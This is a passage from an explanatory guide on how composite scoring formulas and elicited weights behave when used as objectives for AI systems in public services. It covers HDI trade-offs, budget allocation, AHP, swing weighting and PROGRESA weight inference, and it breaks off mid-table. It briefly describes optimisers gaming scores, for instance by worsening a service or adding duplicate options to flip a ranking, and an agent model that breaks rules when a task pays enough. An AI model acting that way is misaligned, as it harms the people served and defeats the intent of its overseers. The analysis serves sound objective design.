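| Minimum | approaches −∞ | 0.40 | no amount is enough |

An office with 0.65 on both indicators would score 0.65 under the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum. The arithmetic mean lets a good result on one indicator offset any failure on the other, even a zero. Under the geometric mean with equal weights, halving one indicator cancels out doubling the other, and a zero on either makes the whole score zero. The harmonic mean is stricter, and with two equally weighted indicators it cannot exceed twice the lower one. The minimum allows no compensation.

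The geometric mean also changes which goalposts matter. Because it multiplies the indicators, dividing one by its range rescales every score by the same factor. If the lower goalpost is fixed, moving the upper one therefore has no effect on the trade-off rates, unless the formula caps values at the upper goalpost. The lower goalpost matters little in a weighted sum except through the range, but it is decisive in a geometric mean because it determines which values count as close to zero.

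Some indices instead subtract a penalty for imbalance. Italian official statistics use one called the Adjusted Mazziotta–Pareto Index, which rescales indicators to run from 70 to 130 and computes

mean − (variance / mean).

This score is reasonable as a description, and with two indicators it equals the harmonic mean. As an objective it is flawed because, unlike the generalised mean, it can fall when an indicator improves. Take five indicators, four at 70 and the fifth at 125. The mean is 81, the variance 484 and the score 75.02. If the fifth improves to 130, the score falls to 74.98, because the added imbalance outweighs the added quality. The drop is tiny, but a system maximising this score could gain by making its best service slightly worse. Anyone converting a published index into an objective should check that the score never falls when an indicator improves.

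### Vetoes and pairwise comparison

A veto caps the combined score when one indicator fails, regardless of the others. The simplest way to build one is to set the indicator to zero below a threshold and take a geometric mean, since an arithmetic mean would let the other indicators offset the zero. da Silva Vieira and colleagues add that a failing case should stay in the ranking with the lowest score. Dropping it would give a poor performer a reason to fail on purpose.

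Vetoes can also arise by accident. If the lower goalpost is the worst value observed, the worst performer on any indicator scores zero on it, and a geometric mean then makes its total score zero as well. While one indicator is at zero, a system optimising the total has no reason to protect the others, because changes in them don't affect the score. In *On Human Development Indicators* (2018), the economist Marc Fleurbaey concludes that, under a geometric or stricter mean, zero should mark a situation so catastrophic that results in other domains no longer matter.

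Pairwise methods do not require indicators to share a common scale. They come from the Marquis de Condorcet's work on elections and treat each indicator as a voter. One plan beats another if it is better on more indicators. A plan's Copeland score is its wins minus its losses, while the Kemeny–Young method selects the ranking that agrees with the largest number of individual comparisons. Analysts summarise dashboards such as the European Commission's Social Scoreboard this way.

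Comparing plans by counting the indicators on which each does better avoids having to set trade-offs between indicators, such as how many days an error is worth. But this ignores the size of differences, so a plan can win by being slightly better on two indicators even if it fails completely on a third. The comparisons can also form a cycle. If three indicators rank three plans as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A system that compares plans two at a time could keep switching among them.

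### Seventeen methods on ten countries

Da Silva Vieira and colleagues tested how much the choice of formula matters in practice by applying 17 methods to ten fictitious countries with five indicators: carbon emissions, material use, life expectancy, education and income. They gave country C the worst results on both environmental indicators and country I the worst on all three social ones.

Most methods produced much the same ranking. Thirteen of the other 16 had a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.99 with the plain arithmetic mean, where 1 means an identical order. Even the minimum, which doesn't let a high score on one indicator offset a low score on another, moved no country by more than two places. Changing the weights while keeping the weighted sum gave a correlation of 0.92, so weights mattered about as much as the type of mean.

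The three exceptions were PROMETHEE (0.75), which converts differences between countries into degrees of preference, and two methods that derive the weights from the data. PROMETHEE used different weights from the baseline, and its correlation with a weighted sum using the same weights was 0.90. The data-derived methods correlated less with the baseline. Principal component analysis (0.55) weights indicators by how they vary together. The environmental indicators moved in the opposite direction to the social ones, so they received negative weights, and country C, the worst polluter, ranked first. The "benefit of the doubt" method (0.56) gives each country the weights that give it the highest score. Country I had the worst life expectancy, education and income of the ten but shared the top score because of its low emissions.

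Both of these results of data-derived weights would be alarming in an AI system's objective. A negative weight on clean air would reward the system for polluting, and a score that reweights itself in favour of whatever the system does well would remove most of the pressure to do anything else.

The reassuring part of the comparison applies less well to an optimiser. The comparison covers ten invented countries, and da Silva Vieira and colleagues warn against interpreting differences in correlation below about 0.1. The larger problem is that a ranking compares existing cases, most of which are fairly balanced, and all these formulas agree on balanced cases. An optimiser searches for new cases and may find them where the formulas disagree most.

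A second test in the same paper is closer to what an agency needs. It compares a balanced profile, with 0.4 on every indicator, to a polarised one, with 1 on the two environmental indicators and 0 on the three social ones. Both score 0.4 under the arithmetic mean. The polarised profile scores 62% as much as the balanced one under the Mazziotta–Pareto index (measured from the bottom of its scale) and zero under the geometric mean. Formulas whose rankings correlate at 0.97 or more can therefore differ completely in how much they penalise abandoning three of the five indicators.

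### The price of a year of life in the HDI

The best-documented dispute about trade-off rates began in 2010, when UNDP changed the HDI from an arithmetic mean to a geometric mean. Critics had complained for years that the arithmetic mean let a gain in income fully offset a loss in health. Martin Ravallion, then director of research at the World Bank, worked out the trade-off rates that the new formula implied.

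The HDI combines income and life expectancy, so it implicitly prices a year of life at the extra income per person that would keep the index unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. Ravallion's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011) puts this price at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, and about $9,000 in the richest. His reply to a defender of the index, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, gives $8,800 for Qatar. A policy that cut life expectancy in Zimbabwe by a year and raised annual income by 52 cents per person would therefore have raised the country's HDI. The price was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, while income was 460 times higher.

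The current formula allows the same calculation. In a geometric mean with equal weights, equal percentage changes in the dimension indices have equal effects. An extra year raises the life index by a proportion of 1/(life expectancy − 20), because 20 years is the zero. An extra dollar raises the income index, which is logarithmic with a zero at $100, by a proportion of 1/(income × ln(income/100)). Dividing one by the other gives

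price of a year = income × ln(income/100) / (life expectancy − 20).

The formula no longer contains schooling or either upper goalpost. The next table applies it to 2023 data from UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025). The last column shows the trade-off under an arithmetic mean of the same indices.

| Country | Income per person | Life expectancy | Price, geometric mean | Price, arithmetic mean |
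|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | $688 | 57.6 | $35 | $70 |
| Zimbabwe | $3,511 | 62.8 | $292 | $358 |
| India | $9,047 | 72.0 | $784 | $921 |
| United States | $73,650 | 79.3 | $8,200 | $7,501 |

The pattern Ravallion found persists but is less extreme. The implied price of an extra year of life expectancy is about 230 times as high in the United States as in South Sudan, while income is 107 times as high. Most of the improvement comes from lowering the income floor, the level at which the income score is zero. As a share of income, the price is ln(income/floor) / (life expectancy − 20). Zimbabwe's share in Ravallion's calculation was under 0.3%, which is possible only if its recorded income was barely above the floor then in use. Today's floor of $100 is far below any country's income.

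Ghislandi, Sanderson and Scherbov (2018), in *A Simple Measure of Human Development*, found the same milder pattern under the 2016 method. Austria could lose 9.3% of its income and keep the same HDI if its life expectancy rose by one year. The figure was 8.6% for Italy, 6.3% for Senegal and 6.2% for Haiti. One more year of average schooling would have made up for a much larger loss of income, 23.3% in Senegal's case.

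Income above the $75,000 cap does not raise the score, so in Qatar no amount of extra income could now make up for a lost year of life expectancy.

Francisco Rodríguez defended the index on UNDP's side. According to Ravallion, Rodríguez argued that such trade-offs are irrelevant to the HDI and that even calculating them is incorrect. Ravallion also reports him as saying that the dollar figures are low because extra income counts for less as countries get richer, and that the new formula's merit is its imperfect substitution. Ravallion replied that substitution "is all about its tradeoffs", so nobody can praise one and dismiss the other. Ravallion is plainly right, especially when an index serves as an AI system's objective, because a system that maximises the index acts on the trade-offs it implies.

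Rodríguez has a stronger case on the cause. The arithmetic column in the table also spans a factor of 107, entirely because income enters as a logarithm. The geometric mean accounts only for the remaining factor of about two. Ravallion replied that the weight on longevity itself had also fallen, substantially in poor countries. This is also true, and in South Sudan the geometric mean still halves the price.

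Fleurbaey, whose paper UNDP commissioned as background, defends the geometric mean on different grounds. He argues that an extra year is better lived in health and comfort than in poverty, so it should add more to a rich country's score. This doesn't make lives in poor countries a lower priority, because the HDI measures how well each country is doing, and priority for the worst-off belongs in a separate formula that combines the countries' scores. UNDP has never published such a formula, and Fleurbaey thinks this is why readers take offence. He calls maximising the plain sum of national HDIs "a very unappealing objective".

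The Human Development Index (HDI) is defensible as a description, but using it as anything else, such as an objective to maximise, is risky. Under the current formula, an extra year of life expectancy adds 0.0053 to the United States' score and 0.0034 to South Sudan's. A system that maximised the sum of the two scores and could give the year to only one country would give it to the United States. Public agencies face the same problem on a smaller scale. An agency that scores each office or claimant also needs a rule for combining the scores. When nobody specifies one, the default is usually a plain sum or average, which gives no priority to those who are worst off.

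Ravallion proposed replacing the geometric mean with an index devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which in its simplest form raises each dimension's score to a power below one and then averages the results. This index allows imperfect substitution between dimensions, at rates that Ravallion considers less troubling in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012). Eduardo Zambrano, in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but rank countries less sensibly. Zambrano traced each defect to a particular axiom, showed how to build an index without those axioms, and proposed asking the public what the trade-offs should be.

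An agency choosing an objective can resolve the paradox more simply. It needs sensible trade-off rates at the point where the system will operate more than it needs a sensible ranking of countries or offices, so it should favor the rates if the two conflict.

### Dividing a budget

It is easiest to see how these formulas affect a decision when an agency splits a single budget between speed and accuracy. Suppose a share s goes to speed and 1 − s to accuracy, and each normalised indicator rises in proportion to its funding, so that speed equals s and accuracy equals 1 − s. The agency thinks speed matters slightly more, so it sets the weights at 0.55 for speed and 0.45 for accuracy.

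If s is the share of the budget spent on speed, the weighted sum is 0.55s + 0.45(1 − s) = 0.45 + 0.10s. It rises with s, so the optimum puts the whole budget into speed. With the weights reversed, everything goes to accuracy. With equal weights, every division of the budget has the same score, so the choice is arbitrary. Two committees that weight speed and accuracy almost equally, but lean slightly in opposite directions, would therefore put their whole budgets into different goals.

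With the geometric mean the optimal share equals the weight, 55%. The minimum is highest when the two indicators are equal, at 50%. For exponents below 1, the general result is

s / (1 − s) = (w₁/w₂)^(1/(1−p)).

Economists call the exponent on the right, 1/(1−p), the elasticity of substitution. It measures how strongly the decision reacts to the weights. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and a small disagreement about weights leads to an all-or-nothing decision.

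But spending rarely has proportional effects. If returns diminish, so that each indicator rises with the square root of the money spent on it, the weighted sum becomes 0.55√s + 0.45√(1 − s), which is highest when the share s is about 60%.

| Formula | Share for speed, weights 0.55/0.45 | Weights 0.45/0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, proportional returns | 100% | 0% |
| Weighted sum, square-root returns | 60% | 40% |
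| Geometric mean, proportional returns | 55% | 45% |
| Harmonic mean, proportional returns | 53% | 47% |
| Minimum, proportional returns | 50% | 50% |

Diminishing returns in the world therefore have the same effect as a lower exponent in the formula. This is why wrong weights did little harm in the earlier benefits office example, where the frontier was curved. An agency that knows its returns diminish can keep a weighted sum, which is easier to explain. The risk is that a capable system may find a way around the diminishing returns, perhaps by automating one task completely. A formula that gave balanced results for years would then lead the system to pursue one indicator at the expense of the others.

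The stricter means have their own drawback, which appears when money becomes less effective at improving one indicator. Suppose a given sum buys only half as much accuracy as before. Maximising the geometric mean still puts 55% of the budget into speed, because multiplying an indicator by a constant does not move the optimum. Maximising the minimum is more questionable, since it cuts speed's share to a third and sends two-thirds of the budget to accuracy precisely because money achieves so little there. If one indicator barely responds to anything the agency can do, a system maximising the minimum will spend nearly the whole budget on it.

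### Good options that no weights select

Weighted sums have a limitation that careful weighting cannot fix. Suppose an office can choose only between three procedures, with these results for speed and accuracy:

- fast and careless: (1, 0)
- slow and exact: (0, 1)
- steady: (0.45, 0.45)

With a weight w on speed, the totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the steady procedure never comes first. Yet no other procedure matches or beats it on every indicator, and many managers would readily choose it. The geometric mean puts it first. With equal weights, so does any generalised mean with an exponent below about 0.87, which means a modest departure from the weighted sum, whose exponent is 1, is enough to change the ranking.

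On a graph, the steady option lies below the straight line between the other two, in a dent in the frontier. Every efficient plan is the best under some score, as the previous section reported, but for a plan in a dent that score cannot be a weighted sum, because weighted sums select only points on the outer edge. An agency that explores its options by trying many sets of weights will never find plans in a dent and may conclude that no compromise exists.

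There is a case for the weighted sum even here. If the office used the fast procedure on half the days and the exact one on the other half, it would average (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the steady option on both indicators. That might be a good policy for stock control or road maintenance, but in benefit claims half the claimants would get a careless decision, which the average would not show.

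Designers of learning systems face the same choice. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward after each action and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses several rewards, one for each goal. The most common approach is to combine them in a weighted sum. This suits the standard algorithms because rewards add up over time, and the weighted sum of the totals equals the total of the weighted sums. As elsewhere, though, a weighted sum cannot select options that lie in a dent in the frontier, whatever the weights.

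With any other formula, the order of operations can change which procedure scores highest. Suppose the designers score the same three procedures with a geometric mean. If they apply it to the year's averages, the alternating procedure scores 0.5 and beats the steady procedure, which scores 0.45. If they apply it to each day and then average the results, the alternating procedure scores 0, because every day has at least one indicator at zero, and the steady procedure wins. A public agency should usually apply the formula at the level where a shortfall causes harm, which for benefits is the individual claim.

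The best-known use of a product of indicators as an AI objective in public policy is the AI Economist, a simulation that Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce published in 2020. Simulated workers gather materials, trade and build houses for income, while a planner learns to set tax rates. The planner's reward is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is total income. Equality is calculated from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, and ranges from 0, when one worker has all the income, to 1, when every worker has the same income. The learned tax rates scored 16% higher on this combined measure than rates set by a prominent formula from tax economics.

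Multiplying two indicators gives the same choices as taking their equally weighted geometric mean. A policy is worth adopting if it raises one indicator by a larger percentage than it lowers the other. Suppose equality stands at 0.50, and a tax cut would lower it to 0.45 while raising productivity by 20%. Equality falls by 10%, but the product rises by 8%, so the planner adopts the cut.

The choice of zero point acts as an implicit weight in the product. If the designers had considered equality of 0.30 already intolerable and set that as zero, the same tax cut would lower equality from 0.20 to 0.15, a fall of a quarter. The product would fall by 10%, and the planner would reject the cut.

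## Choosing weights when people disagree about values

Stating trade-off rates in natural units shows people what a formula will do, but it doesn't settle which rates are right. Two managers can both understand the trade-off between speed and accuracy in decisions and still disagree about it. Builders of composite indicators have often tried to avoid such disagreements by calculating weights from the data. Those weights describe how the indicators vary, not how much each one ought to count, so a builder who adopts them has still made a value judgement, perhaps without noticing.

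*State-of-the-Art Report on Current Methodologies and Practices for Composite Indicator Development* (Saisana and Tarantola, 2002) reviewed 24 published studies for the European Commission and concluded that disputes over weighting methods "cannot be easily resolved". It cites a 1992 assessment by Cox and colleagues that many published weights either were arbitrary products of complicated statistics or had little social meaning.

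### Weights taken from the data

Equal weights are not neutral, because their effect depends on how the builder divides up the subject. If a benefits office gives equal weight to waiting time, errors and help for people who struggle to apply, speed gets a third of the weight. If someone splits waiting time into the wait for a decision and the wait for the first payment, speed gets half, though nobody has argued that it matters more. The HDI avoids this by averaging its two schooling indices before combining education with health and income. Equal weights are justified when people have looked at the dimensions and their goalposts and judged the dimensions equally important.

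Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the indicators that varies most from case to case. Suppose an agency has data from many offices, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two kinds of wait and none between either wait and the error rate. The first principal component gives the waits equal weights and errors a weight of zero. It accounts for 60% of the variation between offices, so it summarises their differences well. An AI system that used it as an objective would ignore errors, even though an error that stops someone's rent money is serious whether or not errors are correlated with delays.

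The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each office the weights that maximise its total score, provided no office would score above 1 with those weights. If three offices have results for speed and accuracy of (0.9, 0.2), (0.3, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.6), all three score 1, because the method can put all the weight on speed for the first, all of it on accuracy for the second, and equal weight on both for the third. The method has some appeal in a report on countries with legitimately different priorities, since none can complain that other people's weights put it last, but it cannot help an agency decide which priorities to have.

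The agency can also use regression if it already has an overall measure it trusts, such as claimants' satisfaction. The regression estimates how strongly each indicator predicts that measure, and the coefficients become the weights. Saisana and Tarantola report the objection that nobody would need a composite if a single variable captured the goal. They also warn that the estimated relationships may not hold outside the range of the data; an optimiser is likely to leave that range.

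### Asking people for weights

The simplest value-based procedure is budget allocation. Each participant divides 100 points among the indicators, and the builder averages the results. People understand the task quickly, but it becomes difficult with more than about ten indicators, and they can assign points without thinking about the effect each point will have.

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, derives weights from comparisons between pairs of criteria. Participants rate how much more important one criterion is than another, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose an official rates accuracy against speed at 3, accuracy against help at 5, and speed against help at 2. The reverse comparisons are the reciprocals, so speed against accuracy is 1/3. With three criteria, Saaty's method gives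 the same weights as taking the geometric mean of each row in the table of comparisons and dividing each mean by their sum.

| | Accuracy | Speed | Help | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| Speed | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Help | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The official's answers are slightly inconsistent. If accuracy is three times as important as speed, and speed twice as important as help, accuracy should be six times as important as help, not five. AHP measures this inconsistency with a consistency ratio, which here is about 0.003. Analysts usually accept anything below 0.1, but a low ratio means only that the official's answers agree with each other.

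The main problem with these weights is that nobody told the official the ranges of the indicators. In a weighted sum where waiting runs from 0 to 40 days and errors from 0% to 20%, the weights make one more percentage point of errors as bad as 5.6 more days of waiting. If a technician sets the top of the error scale at 10% instead, the same percentage point is as bad as 11.3 days. The official was asked only whether accuracy matters more than speed and would have given the same answer in both cases, so that answer cannot have been a judgement about how many days of waiting a percentage point of errors is worth.

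Defenders of AHP can reply that people have typical ranges in mind, and that the agency could print the ranges on the questionnaire. This is a fair reply, but an agency that prints the ranges is close to using a different method, swing weighting.

In swing weighting, participants imagine a service with the worst value on every indicator: a 40-day wait, 20% errors and no help for anyone who struggles to apply. They choose the indicator they would most like to move from worst to best and give that swing 100 points. They then rate the other swings against it. Suppose an official gives 100 points to eliminating errors, 60 to eliminating the wait and 40 to helping everyone who needs it. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. With these weights, cutting the error rate by one percentage point counts as much as cutting the wait by 3.3 days.

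Now suppose the error scale stops at 10%. Eliminating errors is a smaller improvement than before, so an official whose values haven't changed should give it 50 points instead of 100. The weights become 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, but the trade-off rate doesn't change.

| Value of one percentage point of errors | Error scale 0–20% | Error scale 0–10% |
|---|---|---|
| AHP, same answers | 5.6 days | 11.3 days |
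| Swing weighting, answers adjusted to the range | 3.3 days | 3.3 days |

This works only if people adjust their weights to the ranges they are shown. In 1993, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in experiments that people adjust them too little. An agency can check for this by showing two groups different ranges and comparing the resulting trade-off rates.

AHP has another weakness when analysts use it to score options as well as criteria. In its original form, the scores on each criterion are shares that add up to 1, so adding an option changes everyone's share. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed in 1983 that this can reverse a ranking. Applied to three plans and three equally weighted criteria, their numbers are:

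| Plan | Speed | Accuracy | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Plan B wins with 0.47 against 0.45 for A. If someone adds an exact copy of B, A wins with 0.37 against 0.29. An AI system that generates its own options could therefore change the winner by proposing duplicates, even by accident. Fixed goalposts prevent this, as does using AHP only for the weights. The organisation that runs organ allocation in the United States used AHP this way, as the next section describes.

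### Choices, maps and deliberation

A choice experiment doesn't ask for weights at all. Participants see pairs of realistic services and pick one. The analyst then finds the weights that make the observed choices most likely, usually with the logit model

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(V_B − V_A)),

where V is a weighted sum of each service's features. Suppose the fitted weights are −0.05 for each day of waiting and −0.20 for each percentage point of errors, so that one point of errors is worth four days. A service with a 20-day wait and 6% errors has a value of −2.2, and one with a 30-day wait and 3% errors has a value of −2.1. The model predicts that about 48% of people would choose the faster one.

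The results come in natural units, which is an advantage over AHP. But a single set of fitted weights can hide disagreement, because a near-even result could come from people who find the choice difficult or from two camps who find it easy but choose differently.

Multi-criteria mapping, which Andy Stirling developed at the University of Sussex, keeps such disagreements visible. In an interview, each participant picks criteria, scores the options under optimistic and pessimistic assumptions, and sets weights. The researcher then compares the participants' rankings and looks for the reasons behind the differences, without calculating a collective score. The method is well suited to deciding whether to introduce a system. If the system has to rank thousands of claims, someone must still decide how to use the results to set its weights.

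In citizen deliberation, a group of residents, often a random sample, hears evidence, questions experts and debates the issues before making recommendations. SSHRC's *Mapping AI value alignment practices*, a brief from Canada's social science research council, reports that surveys are the most common way to identify shared public values, but that experts recommend moving towards deliberation. One reason is that few people have already decided how much delay they would accept to avoid errors, so they may guess when answering a survey, whereas discussion would have helped them form a view.

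Deliberation also asks people how an agency should act, as well as what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that adding up individual preferences may not track people's welfare or what is morally acceptable. They propose that the people concerned negotiate standards suited to each AI system's role. A claimant may prefer to be served first yet think that the office should start with people who have no money for food, and the agency needs the second opinion. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* discusses algorithms that assign pupils to schools, and warns that methods built on individual preferences may hinder progress towards distributive justice. Parents can rank the schools on offer, but they cannot use a ranking to object that all the good ones are across town.

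Deliberation also has drawbacks. Groups are small, the organisers choose the evidence, and confident speakers can dominate. Finding participants is difficult too. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues describe identifying and engaging all the relevant groups as a practical challenge for AI projects that want to involve the public.

### Inferring weights from past decisions

An agency may already have made thousands of decisions that imply a set of weights. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) develops a way to recover them. The method starts from the fact that an agency may serve one group first because it values that group more or because the group benefits more. If only gains matter and the agency serves a household that gains 10 before one that gains 20, the ranking makes sense only if each unit of gain to the first household counts at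 least twice as much.

In their model, the value of serving a household is

w × (b₁Δv₁ + b₂Δv₂ + … + a),

where each Δv is the household's gain on one outcome, each b is the value the policy places on that outcome, a is the value of serving the household whatever the effect, and w is the weight on that kind of household. The method has two steps. It estimates how much each household would gain, preferably from a randomised trial, and then finds the values of w, b and a that make the programme's actual ranking most likely.

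Björkegren and colleagues applied this to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that from 1997 paid poor families an average of 197 pesos a month, about 20 dollars at the time. Administrators randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998, while the other 186 waited until 2000, so comparing the two groups gives an estimate of the gains. The outcomes were consumption, children's sick days and missed school days. The ranking covered 7,767 households.

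PROGRESA's poverty score ranked indigenous households about 60% higher than otherwise similar ones, but indigenous households also gained much more from the money. Once the model accounts for this, the implied weight on them is slightly negative, so the score did not favour them beyond what their gains justified. The table compares the weights implied by the 1999 score, a 2003 revision, and a 2023 survey of about 430 Mexican residents. A positive weight means more priority than the household's gains alone would justify.

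| | 1999 score | 2003 score | Residents, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | −0.17 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Income (log) | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Household size | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Head finished middle school | −0.73 | −0.42 | −0.07 |

The negative sign for indigenous households in 1999 is not robust. It turns positive when consumption enters the model linearly instead of as a logarithm, or when the analysis uses only who was eligible instead of the full ranking. The finding that larger gains explain most of the apparent preference is more robust. In the model, effects on health and schooling account for less than 1% of the programme's value, although policy documents had stressed both. The estimates for those two outcomes are imprecise, so the low share is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that officials didn't care about them.

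The method needs a good estimate of who gains what, which most agencies don't have. It also needs some characteristics that affect a household's gains but not the priority it deserves. Björkegren and colleagues used details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If officials did care about those details, the method would fail to separate gains from values.

The larger danger for an AI objective is copying an old injustice. Suppose caseworkers have for years given less time to applicants who speak the language poorly. If an analyst infers weights from those decisions on the assumption that they reflect values, these applicants will get a lower weight, and a system that maximises the weighted objective will continue to disadvantage them. Leaving the sensitive characteristic out of the model makes the bias harder to see. Björkegren and colleagues give the example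 of a racially biased policy. If the analyst leaves out race, the bias can look like a preference about income, which seems more acceptable. They advise including characteristics that might be a source of bias as well as those that ought to count. Past decisions can also reflect wrong beliefs about who would benefit.

Inferred weights are therefore more useful for checking a policy than for setting an objective. The same researchers suggest in *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (VoxDev, 2026) that civil society groups could run such "value audits" without the government's permission and take the results to a public hearing. An agency could audit a proposed AI objective in the same way, by working out which weights the system's recommendations imply and asking whether anyone would defend them.

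### Three experiments with elicited values

Between 2016 and 2022, three research groups went beyond surveys and built people's values into algorithms.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) studied kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They first asked 100 online participants which characteristics a kidney policy should and should not consider, and kept the three most popular: age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 participants then chose between fictional patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk alcohol rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or were otherwise healthy. Each participant judged all 28 pairs of the eight possible profiles, which gave 8,092 comparisons across all participants.

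The researchers turned the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a respondent prefers profile i to profile j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). The young, healthy, light-drinking patient scored 1, the same patient with cancer in remission 0.236, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with cancer 0.003. Scores of 1 and 0.236 mean that about 81% of respondents would choose the healthier patient. Freedman and colleagues point out that these scores don't mean saving that patient is more than four times as important as saving the other.

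The researchers had not asked participants to choose between different numbers of patients, such as two with one profile and three with another, so they used the scores only to break ties between solutions that achieved the maximum number of transplants. In simulations, the algorithm matched about 62% of pairs with or without the scores, but when it used them, it matched patients with the most favoured profile nearly twice as often as those with the least favoured. Replacing the scores with almost equal ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, made very little difference.

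The exact weights mattered little here because the algorithm could not trade the number of patients against their scores. They would matter more if it could. One patient with the top profile would then outweigh four with the second under the original scores, but not even two under the almost equal ones.

The food charity 412 Food Rescue, in Pittsburgh, gave participants more control. It matches surplus food from shops and caterers with organisations that can use it, and a fifth of those organisations were receiving 70% of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year spent building a matching algorithm with 23 participants from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation, given facts such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the date of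 the last delivery. A program then fitted a weighted sum to each person's answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who later compared their rule with the fitted model, ten chose the model and five chose their rule.

People's answers depended on how they were asked. One member of staff favoured income and poverty when writing a rule, but gave travel time more weight when comparing pairs, because the pairs reminded them of real deliveries. Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules draws out ideals while comparing cases draws out practical constraints. An agency that uses only one method will learn about only one of the two, and it isn't obvious which should guide a public service. This staff member kept the fitted model.

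For every donation, each participant's model ranks the available organisations, and the algorithm combines these rankings with the Borda rule instead of averaging the participants' weights. With m options, an option gets m − 1 points for a first place, m − 2 for a second, and so on down to zero. In a simulation on records of 1,760 past donations, the algorithm spread food more evenly than the dispatchers had. The Gini index of inequality, which runs from 0 to 100, fell from 68 to 42. The median trip also fell, from 6.15 to 5.5 miles, and more food went to poorer areas. These results are encouraging, but the simulation doesn't show how volunteers would have responded.

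*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster et al., 2022) used votes instead of explicit weights. Groups of four people played an online game in which each chose how much money to put into a shared fund, which grew before the players received their shares. Usually one player started with more than the other three, who had equal sums. A system trained by reinforcement learning to win players' votes designed a rule for sharing the fund. The rule partly made up for unequal starting sums and gave little to people who contributed little of what they had, and a majority preferred it to rules designed by people. Votes can therefore serve as an objective in a small game with clear payoffs. In a public service, the objective of maximising votes would not protect a minority whose votes the system didn't need.

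### Learned trade-offs and weights from language models

Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) criticize most work of this kind for being tied to one setting. In *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, they propose a more general framework for balancing conflicting preferences.

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) question whether anyone should fix the weights in advance. In their model, an agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. With fixed weights, its probability of choosing the task is a logistic function of the task's score minus the rule's score, so a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh any finite weight on the rule. For example, if obeying the rule is worth 5 and the weight on the task is 1, the agent breaks the rule about 5% of the time when the task's value is 2. When the value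 is 8, it breaks the rule about 95% of the time, even if the people judging it would never approve.

Brennan and colleagues instead propose an agent that counts how often people reward each action in each kind of situation and adjusts its behavior to match. With enough experience, it learns both the trade-offs people accept and the actions they never accept. Later training that rewards only task performance can undo this, more easily if the agent's memory is limited. They also warn that the agent would learn bad trade-offs from a manipulated environment just as effectively as it would learn sound ones from a good environment. Their evidence comes from a mathematical model and small neural networks.

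The model's best policy matches frequencies, which fits public administration awkwardly. If people favour accuracy in 20% of cases of a given kind, the agent also favours it in 20% of them. A benefits office that followed this policy would treat identical claims differently, which administrative fairness normally forbids. An agency can still borrow the practice of recording officials' judgements case by case and revising the trade-offs when those judgements depart from the formula.

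Weights can also come from a language model, which can fill in an AHP questionnaire or answer a choice experiment in seconds. This is useful for testing whether the questions make sense. The model is a much weaker source of values. Its answers may pass AHP's check, but the check measures only consistency, and the model is neither affected by the agency's decisions nor authorized to speak for the people who are. The answers can also change with the wording of the prompt, so a builder could keep rephrasing it until the model gave convenient weights. An agency that uses a model to draft weights should treat the draft as a consultant's proposal and put it to the people affected.

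### Combining many people's weights

Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can satisfy three modest conditions together: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking; the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two; and no single person always gets their way. The Borda rule fails the second condition. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. Option b wins with 3 points, against 2 for a and 1 for c. If c is withdrawn, a and b tie, although neither voter has changed how they rank those two.

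Averaging weights avoids Arrow's theorem because weights carry more information than rankings. The price is an assumption that one person's points mean the same as another's. Averaging can also produce a result that suits nobody. Suppose claimants put 80% of the weight on speed and auditors put 80% on accuracy, and the office has three plans:

| Plan (speed, accuracy) | Claimants' score | Auditors' score | Score with averaged weights |
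|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (0.9, 0.3) | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Careful (0.3, 0.9) | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
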